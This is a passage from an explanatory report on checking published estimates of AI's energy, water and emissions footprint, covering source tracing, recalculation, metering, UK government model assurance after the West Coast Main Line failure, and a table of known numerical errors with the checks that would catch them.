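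Tracing a figure to its source sometimes turns up no calculation. Luccioni and colleagues traced a popular claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10%. It comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which equated the saving with the annual emissions of the European Union. The consultancy based the estimate on its experience with clients and repeated it in a report that Google commissioned. That later report describes some projects but does not show how their savings add up to a share of global emissions.

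A comparison with a known total would not have exposed this problem. World emissions are around 50 billion tonnes a year, so 5 to 10% is 2.5 to 5 billion tonnes, and the EU's emissions fall within that range.

Tracing a figure to its source shows how much work went into it, but a weak source does not prove the figure wrong. The 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT started from a remark about cost and was still a fair guess for 2023.

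### Matching boundaries before comparing

A reader comparing two figures can first list what each one counts, what it is divided by, whether it is a mean or a median, and when it applies. The reader can then convert both figures to the narrower boundary, or compare only the components they share.

Luccioni and colleagues report that the energy for 1,000 queries ranges from 0.06 to 3,426 Wh, a factor of 57,000. But the lowest figure is for a tiny model that picks answers out of a given text, while the highest is for a model that writes new text. Among the text-writing models they list, the range is 18.9 to 3,426 Wh, a factor of 181. Energy use also depends on the task when the model is the same, as T5 11b used 28 Wh to classify 1,000 texts and 178 Wh to extract answers from them.

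Two careful measurements can still disagree after this matching. AI Energy Score's result for Llama 3 70B is 1.7 Wh per query, while ML.ENERGY, which imitates commercial conditions, gives about 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B. The models are the same size and both figures cover only the chips, yet one is more than 40 times the other. The most likely reason is batching. AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity unused. Reply length and hardware may also contribute. AI Energy Score is suited to ranking models under equal conditions, while ML.ENERGY is better for estimating the energy use of a busy service.

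### Recalculating from published inputs

One check is to rebuild the estimate from its inputs, then vary the least certain ones to see how much the result changes. Patterson and colleagues could do this for the "five cars" estimate because Strubell and her co-authors had published their calculations.

DSIT's first emissions forecast did not allow this check, but DSIT disclosed more of the inputs in the corrected version. For example, DSIT's list of changes states that the middle scenario uses the emissions factors that the British energy department publishes for policy work, and that the model leaves out the mining of critical minerals and the disposal of old hardware.

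A successful recalculation shows only that the numbers are consistent. DSIT equates 0.2 gigawatts of public-sector computing with 420 exaFLOP/s, and 6.1 gigawatts of private computing with 12,000 exaFLOP/s. Both come to about 2,000 exaFLOP/s per gigawatt, but only because both use the chips' advertised maximum speed, which chips do not reach in real work.

### Metering

Metering energy use avoids guesses about power, batching and reply length, but the result depends on where the meter is placed. A meter on the AI chips alone would have recorded 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh that Google attributes to a Gemini prompt.

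Metered data can also show patterns that are lost in averages. The Ecologist reports that the Environment Agency analysed metered water use at around 200 data centres for 2024–5 and found a clear summer peak. Outsiders can seldom do this kind of analysis. According to *Water use in data centre and AI appendix 2*, a set of British policy recommendations, only two-fifths of operators track their water use, and no reliable dataset covers the whole country.

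The power sensors inside chips also have gaps. Zeyu Yang, Karel Adamek and Wesley Armour tested the built-in power readings of more than 70 Nvidia chips against external meters. On the A100 and H100, which run much of the world's AI, the sensor sampled only a quarter of the running time. If a chip spends equal time at 700 and 300 watts, averaging 500, the reading is 40% too high when every sample falls in a busy period and 40% too low when every sample falls in a quiet one. Repeating a task many times at shifted start times spreads the samples across both periods, and comparing the result with a meter at the plug shows what error remains.

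These errors are small compared with the error caused by using the wrong unit. A tenfold error in a metered figure is more likely to come from the arithmetic done after the reading than from the reading itself.

### Independent review

British government analysts have had formal rules for checking their models since an expensive failure in 2012. The Department for Transport was choosing a company to run trains on the West Coast Main Line and had to decide how much money each bidder's parent company should guarantee in case the business failed. That October, it cancelled the competition after finding serious flaws in the process.

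Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the department's board, led the inquiry. According to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), the model's guarantee figures were nearly 50% too low. The figures were in real terms, which leave out inflation, and officials had not realised they needed to convert them into the higher amounts that bidders would owe. This resembles the confusion of litres and cubic metres, although the error was only a factor of two. Officials had also built the model for another purpose and given bidders guidance based on a different economic assumption.

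The inquiry also found failures that no arithmetic check would have fixed. The committee that set the guarantees departed from the department's published method. Outside lawyers raised a concern within days, but officials appear not to have formally reported it to their superiors in the seven weeks before the announcement. Reviewers had identified significant risks, but the pressure to finish on time outweighed them. In UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Commons committee on public spending, put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million "at the very least".

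That month the heads of the civil service ordered a wider inquiry into government models, which Nicholas Macpherson led and published as HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance*. A working group set up after it wrote the Aqua Book, now in a second edition as the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It assigns four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and agrees what it is for.
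- The analyst does the work and tests it.
- The assurer reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors.
- The approver confirms that enough checking has taken place.

One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. They must establish that the calculation follows its design (verification) and that the design suits the question (validation). Suggested checks include comparing results with independent sources. If time runs out, the analysts should say so in a statement that lists the known limitations.

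How much a model is checked depends on its complexity and the harm an error could do. The National Audit Office's *Framework to review models* (2016) reproduces a scale of checks, from testing by the developer through internal and external peer review to an external audit. The office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 models that departments considered business-critical.

Most of the known cases are ones in which checks failed. The Department for Education made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, and its own checks missed it. The department then commissioned and published an outside review, which praised its staff for taking responsibility. The tax authority has a small team that reviews a sample of its most important models, and the energy department trains staff on a model that contains deliberate errors. Mistakes caught before publication rarely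 become public, so the public record is little help in judging how often these checks work.

DSIT published its first emissions forecast five weeks after the date of the new edition. An assurer who compared the result with any official carbon intensity would have found the error. Under the Aqua Book, departments should be open when things go wrong and share what they learn, but DSIT has not explained what checking took place.

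Outside reviewers' figures also need checking. Gabbatiss, whose analysis for Carbon Brief prompted the correction, equated the highest estimate of emissions from British data centres with the emissions of 11.4 million homes, or "roughly a third" of the country's households. The country has about 28 million households, so the share is about 41%.

### Reporting schemes, assurance and life-cycle reviews

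The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. The public sees combined figures, not those for each site. Many eligible sites did not report in the first round in 2024, and some of the returns had missing or implausible values. A simple test can reject some of the implausible values. For example, a PUE below 1 is impossible because a building cannot use less electricity than the computers inside it. Even complete returns would not give a figure per prompt, since operators do not report the number of prompts they process.

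Companies often pay accountants to examine their environmental reports. Ernst & Young reviews selected totals in Google's report, such as emissions and electricity. The review gives limited assurance, meaning the accountants test less than in a full audit and report whether anything suggests a material error. Google published its figure for a Gemini prompt in a separate paper, outside that review. Checking the company's total electricity would not test how its engineers divided it among prompts.

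The international standard for life-cycle assessment requires a panel to review any study that publicly claims one product is better than a competitor's. Mistral had two consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, review the study behind its estimate of 45 millilitres of water per reply. Such reviewers can examine confidential data and reject an unsuitable method. But Mistral's published summary omits the electricity used per reply, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation and have to trust the review.

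### Whether compulsory disclosure would help

Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require companies that build or run AI to report its environmental effects by model, by pattern of use and by physical infrastructure. Companies would have to explain their measurements, uncertainties and how they divide shared energy. Governments could enforce this by making access to funding and public markets depend on reporting, and public bodies could demand the same information before buying AI services. They also call for common standards of verification, which do not yet exist.

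Much of this would help outsiders who now have to guess. The 140 Wh estimate for an email depended on the unknown size of GPT-4, and the "five cars" estimate depended on unclear details of Google's neural architecture search. Neither guess would have been necessary if the developers had published a mean for each main type of use and stated what it included.

Disclosure would have done little to stop copying and conversion errors. The Chilean utility had disclosed its water figure, and Google's annual electricity use was public when EPRI printed it a thousand times too low. Luccioni and colleagues' own table gives 356 MWh for training Llama 7B, although Meta had published a figure of 36 MWh. Publishing more numbers would also create more chances to miscopy one, so a disclosure rule needs standard units and a machine-readable table.

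Companies object that such figures would help competitors. The paper replies that food producers list ingredients and drug makers disclose side effects, yet both industries remain competitive. The comparison only partly holds, because an ingredient list does not reveal how much a factory sells or what each item costs to make. Energy figures broken down by model and pattern of use could reveal something about a company's sales and unit costs. Ebert and colleagues argue that rivals could infer little from a total, but that argument does not cover such detailed data. A rule could avoid most of the problem by requiring companies to disclose the mean and median energy for a few standard tasks and having an auditor check the confidential records behind them.

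Luccioni and colleagues would make the location-based method compulsory for carbon reporting, because they think clean-electricity certificates let companies understate their emissions. Google's location-based and market-based figures differ by a factor of 3.7. Requiring both figures would let readers see the effect of clean-electricity contracts and stop anyone from comparing one company's location-based figure with another's market-based one.

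The paper also recommends that buyers ask suppliers for an AI Energy Score "or an equivalent". Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, who co-wrote the paper, created that score. The recommendation may still be sound, but there is a 40-fold gap between the score and ML.ENERGY, so a buyer could not use the score to estimate how much electricity a commercial service uses.

### The errors and the checks

The table lists the easiest check that would have exposed each error and the people who publicly exposed it. "None known" means there is no known public correction or challenge.

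| Error | Too high or low by | Check | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos data centre against residents' water | 1,000, high | divide by people and days | Masley, a blogger |
| half an hour of streaming video | 8, high | convert to watts | Kamiya, an IEA analyst |
| bottle of water per email | 54 to 270, high (Masley's estimate) | multiply by daily prompts | Masley |
| 3 Wh as a current figure for ChatGPT | about 10, high | recalculate with newer inputs | Epoch AI |
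| Google's design search ("five cars") | 88, high | recalculate from the developer's records | Patterson and colleagues, including the researchers who ran it |
| DSIT's first emissions forecast | about 100, low | divide by kilowatt-hours | Gabbatiss at Carbon Brief, a news site |
| DSIT's water forecast | probably 1,000, high | compare with national water use | none known |
| EPRI's figure for Google's electricity | 1,000, low | divide by searches | none known |
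| Fast Company's figure for a coding prompt | 1,000, high | carry the units through | none known |
| training energy of Llama 7B | probably 10, high | trace to Meta's paper | none known |
| England's water supply in Kenny's report | 1,000, high | divide by people | none known |
| Australia's water use "tripling" | 3,000, high | compare with national water use | bristoliver, a reader |
| peak water demand as daily demand in The Times | 2.1, high | trace to Water UK | Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation |
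| "1.1bn" cubic metres in Kis and colleagues' post | 4, low | trace to the original range | none known |
| AI's water and "1.3 billion people" | 2.5, high | match the boundaries | none known |
| land footprint in CIBSE Journal | 2.6 million, low | compare with East Anglia | none known |
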